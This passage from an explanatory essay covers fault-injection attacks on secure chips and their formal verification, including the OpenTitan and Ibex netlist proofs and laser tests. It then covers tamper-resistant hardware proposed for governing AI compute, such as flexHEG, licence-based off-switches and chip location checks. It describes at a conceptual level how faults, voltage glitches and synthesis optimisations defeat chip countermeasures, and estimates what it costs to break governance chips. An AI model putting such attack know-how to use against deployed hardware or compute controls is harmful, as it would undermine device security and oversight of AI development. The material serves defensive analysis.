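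Two copies don't help if a single fault can reach both. If A and B load their value from the same wire, a fault on that wire gives both the same wrong value, and the comparator detects no difference. The synthesis program can also undo the protection. To save space, it may replace two registers that always contain the same value with one, which the comparator then compares with itself. Engineers therefore check the netlist rather than the source code.

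### Weak spots in the encryption unit

*SYNFI* (Nasahl, Osorio and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that checks netlists in this way. The team included engineers from Google and lowRISC. The user picks part of the circuit, a starting state and a number of faults. SYNFI makes two copies of that part, changes what one or more gates do in one copy, and uses a solver to check whether the outputs can differ without raising an alarm. It can also check whether a fault leads to a particular state, such as debugging.

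The AES encryption unit had no protection against faults at the time, and SYNFI found several places where a single fault could compromise it. AES scrambles data in a fixed number of rounds, and a fault in the round counter can make the chip stop early, which weakens the encryption. Another fault can set the signal that a result is ready, so that the unit outputs the data before encryption is finished.

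The team repaired both. The chip now also counts the remaining rounds downwards, and the two counts must always add up to the total. For the "ready" signal, three copies of the control circuit each produce one bit, with 011 for yes and 100 for no. An attacker has to change all three bits, because any other pattern raises an alarm. The team then checked the repairs:

| Circuit | Faults at once | Combinations tried | Successful | Time |
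|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round counter, unprotected | 1 | 18 | 56% | 4 seconds |
| Round counter, repaired | 2 | 34,652 | 0.13% | 6 minutes |
| "Ready" signal, unprotected | 1 | 31 | 84% | 4 seconds |
| "Ready" signal, repaired | 2 | 170,982 | None | 1 hour |
| "Ready" signal, repaired | 3 | 35.2 million | 0.02% | 38 hours |

The number of fault combinations grows very quickly with each extra fault, and the last run needed a 72-core server even though the circuit is tiny. The repairs also take up space on the chip. One copy of the control circuit takes up the area of about 211 simple gates, and the whole protected block, which includes other countermeasures, takes up the area of about 909. The team contributed the repairs to OpenTitan.

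These guarantees apply only to the states the team chose. The team checked the repaired counter only as it goes from 1 to 2, and argued that one such step is enough to see whether the synthesis program has removed the redundancy. That is reasonable for this purpose, but it does not prove the guarantees for every state of the counter.

### Four bits that became two

SYNFI also examined the life cycle controller, which tracks whether the chip is in a factory, with a customer or back at the manufacturer for repair. Lotz and colleagues had modelled such phases in 1999 but did not include faults. The repair state allows debugging, so the chip enters it only after checking a 128-bit token three times. SYNFI found no single fault that gets past any of the three checks. Skipping all three takes at least seven simultaneous bit flips, because the designers gave the states bit patterns that differ from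 one another in at least seven places.

Before entering the repair state, the chip erases its flash memory. The signal for this has four bits, 1001 for on and 0110 for off, so changing one into the other should take four faults. SYNFI found that two were enough. The two outer bits always match, as do the two inner bits, so the synthesis program had saved space by storing only one bit of each pair. A reviewer of the source code would still have seen four bits. The team fixed this by telling the synthesis program not to change these registers.

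One weakness remained in the counter that limits the chip to 24 attempted or completed changes of state. A single fault can stop the count from going up, because one gate controls all three bits that should change. Nasahl and colleagues consider this attack impractical because it gives the attacker only one extra attempt. An attacker who could repeat the fault every time might get around the limit, but would still have practically no chance of guessing a 128-bit token. The team also tried a million combinations of up to three faults, and none reset the count to zero. This was only a sample, so it is weaker evidence than the exhaustive checks.

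### A proof for the whole processor

A processor is harder to check than a counter. A wrong bit can sit in a register for thousands of clock cycles before the program reads it, so simulating any fixed number of cycles may miss the damage. Tollec, Hadžić and colleagues (2024), in *Fault-Resistant Partitioning of Secure CPUs for System Co-Verification against Faults*, solve this with induction, the method that also works for the rule in Samsung's memory unit. They divide the registers into groups and prove that each clock cycle preserves this property:

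```
either   the number of groups with errors is at most the number of
         faults so far, and the processor's outputs are correct
or       an alarm goes off within the permitted delay
```

In the lockstep design, each copy of the processor is one group. A fault may corrupt the whole first copy, but it cannot spread to the second, and the comparator detects the error as soon as the first copy's output is wrong. The solver checks every state that satisfies the property, including states in which an earlier error is still undetected. So if one clock cycle preserves the property, the property holds for runs of any length and for any program.

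A program finds the groups by starting with each register in its own group and merging groups whenever the solver finds a fault that spreads too far without an alarm. If *k* or fewer groups are left, the attempt has failed, because *k* faults could then corrupt everything. A failure doesn't necessarily mean the circuit is weak, so someone has to examine the solver's counterexamples.

Tollec and colleagues applied this to a development version of Ibex with its countermeasures, which is about as large as 130,000 simple gates. They allowed one bit to flip for a moment, anywhere in the circuit:

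| Part | Places for a fault | Undetected harmful faults | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register file | 8,331 | 172 | 1.5 minutes |
| Register file, repaired | 8,667 | 0 | 1.5 minutes |
| Both processor copies and comparator | 116,561 | 0 | 25 hours |
| Whole processor | 125,080 | None besides the 172 | 42 hours |

The analysis of the whole processor leaves out the instruction cache and the sleep mode.

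The 172 faults are in the register file, which stores the values that a program is working on. Each value has an error-detecting code, but the circuit that selects which value to read had no protection. If a fault makes this circuit select the wrong register, the selected value still has a valid code, because the contents of that register have not changed. Lockstep does not detect the error either, because both copies of the processor share one register file and receive the same wrong value.

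Tollec and colleagues added a check on the selection and proved that the repaired register file detects any single bit flip. Despite the added check, the repaired version is slightly smaller than the original.

The other discovery was a single bit that switches the comparator off when it is 0. The chip needs this bit just after a restart, when the delay between the two copies makes their outputs differ. A fault in this bit does no harm by itself, but it keeps the next fault from raising an alarm. The solver had set the bit to 0, so the program at first merged all the registers of the lockstep design into one group, which proves nothing. The proof succeeded once the team assumed that the bit starts at 1.

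OpenTitan accepted changes to address both problems, and they were part of the project by September 2024, a few months before production began. Because designers finish a chip well before production starts, it isn't clear whether the chips in Chromebooks contain these changes.

### What the 172 faults could do to a program

The team then simulated the 172 faults while the original processor ran different programs. The most important program was the part of OpenTitan's start-up code, about 2,500 instructions long, that checks a signature. None of 122,048 simulated faults made the chip accept an unauthorised program, because the code has its own checks.

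The team also tested eight versions of a benchmark PIN check that is not part of OpenTitan, and these did worse. A single fault was enough to bypass any of six versions, including the one with the most countermeasures. In one attack, the processor reads the entered or the stored PIN from the wrong address, so it compares a PIN with itself. Repeating that comparison would presumably give the same wrong answer.

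CEA-List, a French institute that took part in the work, describes it in *Analyzing robustness of secure systems against fault injection attacks* as the first demonstration that a processor and its boot code withstand fault injection. This claim is too strong for the boot code, since Tollec and colleagues note that their simulation does not cover all inputs and gives no general guarantee. The proof for the repaired processor is stronger because it holds for every program, as long as only one bit flips.

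Two faults defeat the design, as its developers expected. An attacker can corrupt both copies of the processor in the same way, or corrupt one and suppress the alarm. Designs meant to withstand more faults can also fail at the comparator. The same method found three-fault attacks on a published AES circuit that was supposed to detect three faults. The faults hit the calculation, its redundant counterpart and the comparison. When the team assumed that 22 particular bits in the comparator could not be wrong, the proof for three faults succeeded after about 56 hours.

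### Encrypting each function separately

SCRAMBLE-CFI, the proposal by Nasahl and Mangard, protects a program's control flow, the order in which it executes its instructions. It makes use of the fact that OpenTitan can encrypt its program memory. The compiler gives each function its own number, which changes the key for that function's code. Before calling a function, the program writes the function's number into a special register:

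1. In normal operation, the number matches and the processor decrypts the function correctly.
2. If a fault sends the processor to a different function, the number is wrong and the code decrypts to nonsense.
3. The processor soon meets an instruction that does not exist and raises an alarm.

Functions that a program selects while it runs must share a number at their entrance, so an attacker can still swap one for another. The method also does not stop the processor from taking the wrong branch within a function. If an attacker skipped the jump in the PIN check, the code would still decrypt correctly, because the processor would not have left the function.

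Nasahl and Mangard measured the overhead in a simulation of the chip. Test programs ran 7% slower on average, with slowdowns ranging from 0.2% to 143%. Programs that constantly call small functions slowed the most. Programs grew by 1.7% on average and the processor by 4%.

The SCRAMBLE-CFI paper recommends its scheme as a smaller alternative to lockstep, which more than doubles the size of the processor. But by the paper's figures, the Ibex processor takes up only 3.4% of the chip's area, so a second copy adds only a few percent to the whole chip. Lockstep also catches wrong branches within a function. It therefore seems the better choice for a chip like OpenTitan, while SCRAMBLE-CFI might suit a smaller chip or serve as a backup if an attacker disables lockstep's comparator.

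### Lasers on the finished chip

*Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes physical tests of OpenTitan chips by Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute. The institute tested both early engineering samples and the production version. It exposed the silicon by etching and milling, then used lasers, electromagnetic pulses and side-channel measurements on the processor, the memory and the cryptographic units. It located important circuits by the faint light they emit, as Plin did on the RP2350. lowRISC supplied special test firmware, which probably spared the institute much of the searching that Ledger Donjon had to do on the Tangem card.

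Fraunhofer AISEC reports identifying "key security vulnerabilities and hardening measures", but does not name any. Its *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* adds that the work led to several hardening measures that will benefit future chips. This suggests that the laboratory found something worth fixing, but outsiders cannot tell whether a laser got past the lockstep comparator or whether chips already on sale are affected. The institute has also joined the OpenTitan project as its testing partner, so it is less independent than the title implies.

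OpenTitan publishes its test programs along with its design, so outsiders with a laser bench and a suitable chip may be able to repeat the experiments. The laboratories that test Samsung's chips do not publish anything comparable.

None of this certifies the chip. Fraunhofer AISEC's mention of EAL7 refers to the certified laboratory site. lowRISC calls OpenTitan's designs "security certified" without naming a certificate, and offers to help customers obtain one under the Common Criteria. The testing partnership is meant to ensure that the design meets "the highest evaluation assurance levels". According to CEA-List, ANSSI is looking into formal methods for its own analysis of OpenTitan.

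### From the netlist to the silicon

The gate-level proofs apply to a real chip only if its silicon matches the netlist. After synthesis, other programs place the gates and may simplify the circuit again. Nasahl and colleagues say engineers need to repeat the check on the resulting netlist, because a later program could merge the same bits that the synthesis program had merged.

The number of faults one attack can cause is also uncertain, because a netlist does not show which gates are neighbours. A proof for *k* = 1 covers a laser pulse that flips one bit. If the two registers in the example above sit side by side, one pulse might flip both, and the proof would not apply. Moro and colleagues saw the same problem in software when one electromagnetic pulse removed two instructions. Placing the copies far apart helps against a laser, but not against a voltage or clock glitch that corrupts many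 registers at once. The chip then depends on the lockstep delay and its sensors.

These proofs also leave out the sensors, because every wire in a netlist is either 0 or 1 and there is no voltage or light for a sensor to measure. As with the modelled alarm reaction on Samsung's S3D350A, only tests can show whether a laser pulse sets off an alarm. CEA-List says two projects that began in late 2024 will compare such predictions with laboratory measurements and develop more realistic attacker models.

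### Why designers still want such proofs

Correcting a finished chip requires manufacturing a new version, as Raspberry Pi had to do with the RP2350 and Tropic Square with TROPIC01. Fixing the unprotected selection circuit in Ibex took only a small change to the source code.

CEA-List also argues that laboratory tests are expensive and that their results depend on the tester and the equipment. The tests certainly cover fewer cases. Trying a fault at each of the 125,080 places in Ibex, in each of the 1,907 clock cycles of the simulated signature check, would require about 239 million attempts. At 30 attempts a second, the rate of IOActive's test rig, this would take three months for one program with one input, even if a laser could hit each gate separately. The solver took less than three days, and its result holds for every program.

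A proof that covers single flips also lets the laboratory concentrate on the cases that the solver did not rule out, which are pairs of faults, faults in the wiring that both copies share, and pulses wide enough to hit several gates.

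## Tamper-resistant hardware for AI governance

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic that AI needs. Few companies can make them and a large cluster is hard to hide, so several researchers have proposed enforcing rules on AI through the chips. A chip could report its location, prove what it is computing, or stop working without a licence. These functions would have to work even though the chip's owner may want to get round them, which is much the same problem that smart card makers have worked on for decades.

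### Licences, attestation and sealed enclosures

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a security module on powerful data-centre AI chips. The module would check that the chip runs genuine firmware and holds a valid licence, and could stop the chip if either check failed. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Kulp and colleagues at RAND examined two limits. Under "offline licensing", each licence allows a chip a limited amount of computing. Under a "fixed set", a chip can connect only to a small group of other chips, too few to train a large model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that controls on networking could also help protect a company's models from theft.

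The British research agency ARIA commissioned a study of the most ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne et al., 2025) describes two main parts: a "guarantee processor" that monitors the accelerator and checks its work against agreed rules, and a "secure enclosure" that protects both from tampering. The rules are software, so governments could change them without replacing the chips.

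Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, concentrate on a version called the interlock, in which the guarantee processor sits on the path that data takes in and out of the accelerator. A made-up example shows how this could enforce a treaty that limits the size of training runs:

1. The guarantee processor counts the computing that goes into a run.
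2. It signs the total with a private key that never leaves the enclosure.
3. An inspector checks the signature with the matching public key, and learns the total without seeing the model.
4. At the limit, the interlock stops passing data to the other accelerators, and the run cannot continue.

The signed total is an attestation, which is a signed statement from a chip about itself or the software it runs. It is reliable only if the signing key stays secret and the guarantee processor counts correctly.

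*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) calls for "provably compliant hardware", which would run a program only if it came with a mathematical proof that the program obeys the rules. Such a proof may be very hard to find but is easy to check, so no one would need to trust whoever wrote the program.

### Location checks in late 2026

Location checks are the closest of these ideas to wide use, because the United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and wants to catch smugglers. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that over 450,000 such chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

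The usual method measures how quickly a chip answers. A trusted server sends a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which sets a limit on the distance:

```
greatest distance   =  200 km per millisecond × round-trip time / 2

10 milliseconds     →  at most 1,000 km away
1 millisecond       →  at most 100 km away
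```

A slow network can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. Several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to distinguish neighbouring data centres reliably. It also can't show who is using a chip over the internet.

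*Tracking AI Chips*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that these timing checks, combined with physical inspections, are the most feasible approach. It predicts that they will produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to their "significant shortcomings".

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has a tool called Fleet Intelligence that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud companies outside the US that rent out its chips will have to use the tool. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that its records feed audits by the US Commerce Department. The number of chips covered is less than a quarter of the number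 supposedly smuggled in two years. Nvidia has not given a start date, and Voltgrid News repeats a report that the attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations.

Congress may soon make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require "chip security mechanisms" on advanced AI chips before export. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* lists export certificates, regular check-ins with a server, and software that authenticates the chip as possible mechanisms. None of these is a physical defence, though exporters would have to report credible evidence of tampering. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. All three were in the House's final version on 9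 December, and Congress was expected to vote within days, according to the Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

Industry accounts conflict on whether chip tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (Newsroom America, 2026) says that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia staff had privately said they could do it. Nvidia did not confirm this, though less than three weeks later it made its own tool mandatory for some customers. Feasible here means that the check works on an honest owner's chips, not that it would withstand a dishonest owner with a laboratory.

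### What each design does about physical attack

Tamper resistance makes a device hard to interfere with. Tamper evidence means that interference leaves visible traces, which help only if someone looks for them. A device with tamper response reacts by itself, for example by erasing its keys. The proposals combine these with proof and inspection in different ways:

| Proposal | Main protection against physical attack | What it depends on |
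|---|---|---|
| Security module with licences | Tamper evidence at first, stronger resistance later | Inspectors with access to the chips |
| flexHEG | A sealed enclosure with tamper response | Sensors that notice every useful attack |
| Embedded off-switch | Thousands of separate checks on each chip | The checks not sharing a weakness |
| Provably compliant hardware | Proof | The hardware matching its mathematical model |
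| Timed location check | Inspection of suspicious chips | A key that stays inside the chip |

CNAS distinguishes between owners who would attack their chips only if they could hide it and owners who would do so openly. Inspections can deter the first group, so their chips mainly need to show signs of tampering, while the second group's chips must withstand the attack itself. CNAS would therefore start with tamper-evident chips in places that inspectors can visit and aim for tamper-proof ones later.

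An early flexHEG paper, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), sets the far stricter condition that nobody can bypass the check, even with "highly sophisticated physical tampering", without making the device permanently useless. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) intend the design to resist even states and to be open to audit so that rival governments could trust it. No chip discussed so far has publicly met such a standard. TROPIC01, which is also largely open, was first broken after about five weeks.

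An enclosure around an accelerator is also harder to build than a shield on a smart card. Nvidia's H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the enclosure has to let that heat out while letting power and data in. Designers would presumably have to put the voltage regulators inside it, so the owner cannot tamper with the voltage the chip receives.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 accelerators worth $30,000 each, and 1% of the enclosures wrongly detect tampering each year. If every alarm destroys an accelerator, the owner loses 100 of them, or $3 million, a year. Tangem faced the same trade-off on a smaller scale and made its firmware more tolerant of alarms. Erasing only the keys would be cheaper, since someone trustworthy could inspect the device and install new ones, but the process for replacing keys would then need protection too.

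*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) tries to avoid having one decisive check at all. An off-switch in the chip's firmware could have single points of failure, so the paper proposes thousands of small "security blocks" spread over the chip. Each block controls some essential operation and checks permission independently:

1. The block generates a random number.
2. The licensing authority signs the number with its private key.
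3. The block checks the signature with the authority's public key.
4. If the signature is valid, the block allows its part of the chip to work for a limited time.

The random number prevents an old licence from being reused. The block stores only a public key, so an attacker who reads it out gains nothing.

If there were 5,000 blocks and an attacker needed one minute to permanently disable each, a single chip would take 83 hours, far longer than the two hours of work per Tangem card. This assumes that the attacker has to disable the blocks one at a time. One voltage glitch can disturb both of OpenTitan's processor copies, and thousands of identical blocks could also share a weakness. The design also lets whoever holds the signing key switch off other people's computers, so that key would need at least as much protection as the chips.

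In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that an adversary with physical access might be able to extract the key that location checks rely on. They propose identifying each chip by its physical quirks instead. TROPIC01 similarly derives some of its keys from manufacturing differences. In small tests, Tee and Happel re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy. Small tests cannot show whether such a fingerprint stays recognisable among hundreds of thousands of chips, after years of heat and wear.

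### An owner with time, samples and a motive

A bank card's chip mostly has to protect its owner from a thief. A governance chip may have to resist its owner, which changes nearly every part of the threat:

| | Bank card or wallet | AI accelerator under a usage rule |
|---|---|---|
| Likely attacker | A thief | The owner, perhaps a state or a company it supports |
| Time | Until the real owner notices the loss | The chip's whole working life |
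| Samples | One, or a few | Hundreds or thousands, some of which the attacker can afford to destroy |
| Gain | One account or wallet | A computing cluster, possibly with military value |
| Who notices | The owner | Nobody, unless the chip reports it or an inspector looks |

Owners have attacked their own satellite television cards and game consoles for decades, and the chip that Christopher Tarnovsky opened in 2010 was of a type used in those cards. But a television company could replace its cards every few years, and it lost only subscriptions in the meantime.

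Certification has no separate level for state attackers. On ENISA's scale, an attacker who takes three years to discover an attack gets the same score for time as one who needs five months. An AVA_VAN.5 certificate would therefore provide fairly little assurance against a government laboratory willing to put in the effort that the required 31 points represent.

AI accelerators have not met even that standard. Nvidia's H100 is certified at Level 2 of 4 under FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic modules, according to Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*. Level 2 requires tamper evidence, but protection against fault injection is required only at Level 4.

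### What it would cost to open 10,000 chips

Once Ledger Donjon had developed its attack on Tangem cards, it needed about two hours per card in a laboratory worth about $250,000. At the same rate, attacking 10,000 accelerators would take 20,000 hours, or about 833 days on one bench running day and night and about 83 days on ten.

The ten benches would cost $2.5 million, or $250 per accelerator, and two hours of an operator's time at $100 an hour would add $200. If each accelerator is worth $30,000, equipment and labour come to about 1.5% of its value. Breakage could easily cost more. If one accelerator in twenty is destroyed during the attack, the average loss is $1,500 per accelerator, over three times the cost of equipment and labour. A defence that makes attacks destructive may therefore protect an expensive chip better than one that adds a few hours to each attack.

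The time per chip starts to matter once it reaches days:

| Work on each chip | One bench | Ten benches | 100 benches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 833 days | 83 days | 8 days |
| 1 day | 27 years | 2.7 years | 100 days |
| 1 week | 192 years | 19 years | 1.9 years |

A hundred benches would cost $25 million, less than a tenth of what the 10,000 accelerators are worth. A state could afford that, though it might struggle to find a hundred trained operators. Delaying an attacker is still useful because accelerators lose value as faster ones appear. If each chip took a week of work, the attack might be pointless for anyone with ten benches.

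The two-hour figure comes from a smart card, and the time for an accelerator could be much shorter or much longer. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on about 814 square millimetres of silicon, whereas a card chip covers a few square millimetres. The H100's transistors are also much smaller, so a laser spot of the same size hits more of them at once. The attacker has to return the accelerator to service, where it must keep running hot for years, while a thief needs a wallet card to work only once. A rule that the chip checks every day may require a fault every day, much like the start-up fault on TROPIC01. A manufacturer can also send new firmware to accelerators, which Tangem cannot do for its cards.

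The smart card industry has designed chips to resist lasers and glitches since about 2000 and puts every product through test attacks before sale, while designers of AI accelerators have mostly worked on speed. The part of an accelerator that enforces a rule may be a small controller, so the size of the rest of the chip might not slow an attacker down much.

These figures would be irrelevant if the manufacturer put the same key into every chip, because one successful extraction would compromise the whole fleet at almost no further cost per chip. An attacker could take three years and ruin a hundred samples to get that one success. A master key from which the manufacturer computes all the others would create the same risk. Separate keys also need sound key generation, as the ROCA flaw in Infineon's chips showed.

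### Published attacks on server and AI processors

Researchers have already injected faults into processors that resemble accelerators much more than smart cards do. Buhren, Jacob and colleagues (*One Glitch to Rule Them All*, 2021) used voltage glitches to run their own code on the secure processor inside three generations of AMD server chips, and extracted keys that would let them forge attestations. Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, 2021) used the same method to defeat the start-up protection of Nvidia's Tegra X2, a chip for cars and other machines, by re-enabling a loader that Nvidia had meant only for factory use.

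In 2025, three teams published attacks on confidential computing, which is meant to keep data secret even from the server's owner. The attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, broke it on Intel and AMD servers by intercepting the traffic between processor and memory, using equipment costing about $1,000 or less. They inject no faults, but they are relevant because TEE.fail also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, which in a confidential computing system depends partly on the server's processor.

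Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised protection against someone who can attach hardware to the machine. Cloud customers can often accept that limit because the cloud company would risk its reputation by tampering with the machine, but a treaty inspector cannot, because the inspected party runs the machine.

The AMD result also shows a limit of giving each processor its own key. Researchers could use a key from one processor to attest to software on a machine they had never touched. The verifier therefore needs a register of every chip, and has to know which chip should be responding and revoke a key as soon as it looks compromised. CSET similarly recommends, for location checks, that one central body be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after a resale.

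### Whether compliance can be proved

Tegmark and Omohundro base their case on the assumptions that cheap and extremely reliable hardware can check proofs, and that people can model physical systems precisely enough to prove things about them. Fault injection is a problem for both assumptions because it pushes a chip out of the conditions in which it is reliable and the digital model applies. A proof checker also has to accept or reject the program based on its result, and TROPIC01's mathematically sound signature check failed at that step.

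Andrew Dickson criticised this approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols, so using one to guarantee something about a physical machine requires a good enough model and precise measurements of that particular machine. A stranger can check a mathematical proof without trusting the sender, but to check a guarantee about a machine, they must also inspect the machine, and keep inspecting it, to know that it still matches the model.

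For a governance chip, the argument looks like this:

```
if    the silicon behaves like the model, whatever the owner does to it
and   the keys have never left the chip
then  the chip runs only permitted work
```

A proof can show that the third line follows from the first two, but the first two are claims about a particular object in a data centre whose owner may be trying to make them false.

Dickson seems right about this, but the gap between model and reality is narrower for some components than for others. Designers build digital circuits to behave like logic, so a model of them is much closer to reality than a model of a living cell or a crowd. The netlist proofs for OpenTitan even include faults in the model, though only single bit flips. Nothing comparable exists for tamper sensors or enclosures, which the flexHEG design relies on to resist physical attackers.

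Formal proofs would still be useful, for the same reason as on smart cards. They can rule out software flaws in the guarantee processor, which an attacker could exploit on every accelerator in the world within days. The attacker would then have to work on chips one at a time. But the proofs would have to cover the functions that matter, and makers of certified card chips may prove only a few.

### The case for imperfect protection

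Most supporters don't claim that a chip can stop every attack. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that even an insecure location check adds a layer of defence, because it gives an early signal and raises the risk for smugglers. Interfering with the timing would probably produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, and a chip that stops responding is also suspicious.

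Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, rejected the Chip Security Act as "not currently a viable solution" and thought it would do more harm than good. Nvidia's tool has since weakened the objection about viability. A remaining danger is that officials may trust the location check too much and cut back on inspections, which do not depend on the chip.

Inspections can be surprisingly effective if tampering leaves marks. Suppose that an owner has altered 1,000 of 10,000 accelerators, and an inspector examines 30 at random:

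```
chance of missing all of them  =  (1 − share altered) ^ number examined
                               =  0.9 ^ 30
                               =  about 4%
```

If the owner has altered only 100 accelerators, the inspector has to examine about 300 for roughly the same result. Small-scale cheating is therefore much harder to catch, but a hundred accelerators are of little use for training a leading model. Inspection works better for enforcing rules about large clusters, which are the focus of most of these proposals. It also means that the hardware only has to resist tampering until the next visit.

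This works only if the inspector gets to choose the accelerators and can recognise an altered one. Opening a Tangem card for the laser left obvious damage, but the voltage glitches that the researchers used on both AMD's and Nvidia's processors don't require opening the package. An inspector who looked only for damaged chips might well miss such an attack. Inspectors can therefore rely on visible damage much more for an accelerator in a sealed enclosure, where an attacker must break the seal to reach the power supply, than for the ones now in data centres. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* still treats protection against tampering by states as an open research problem.
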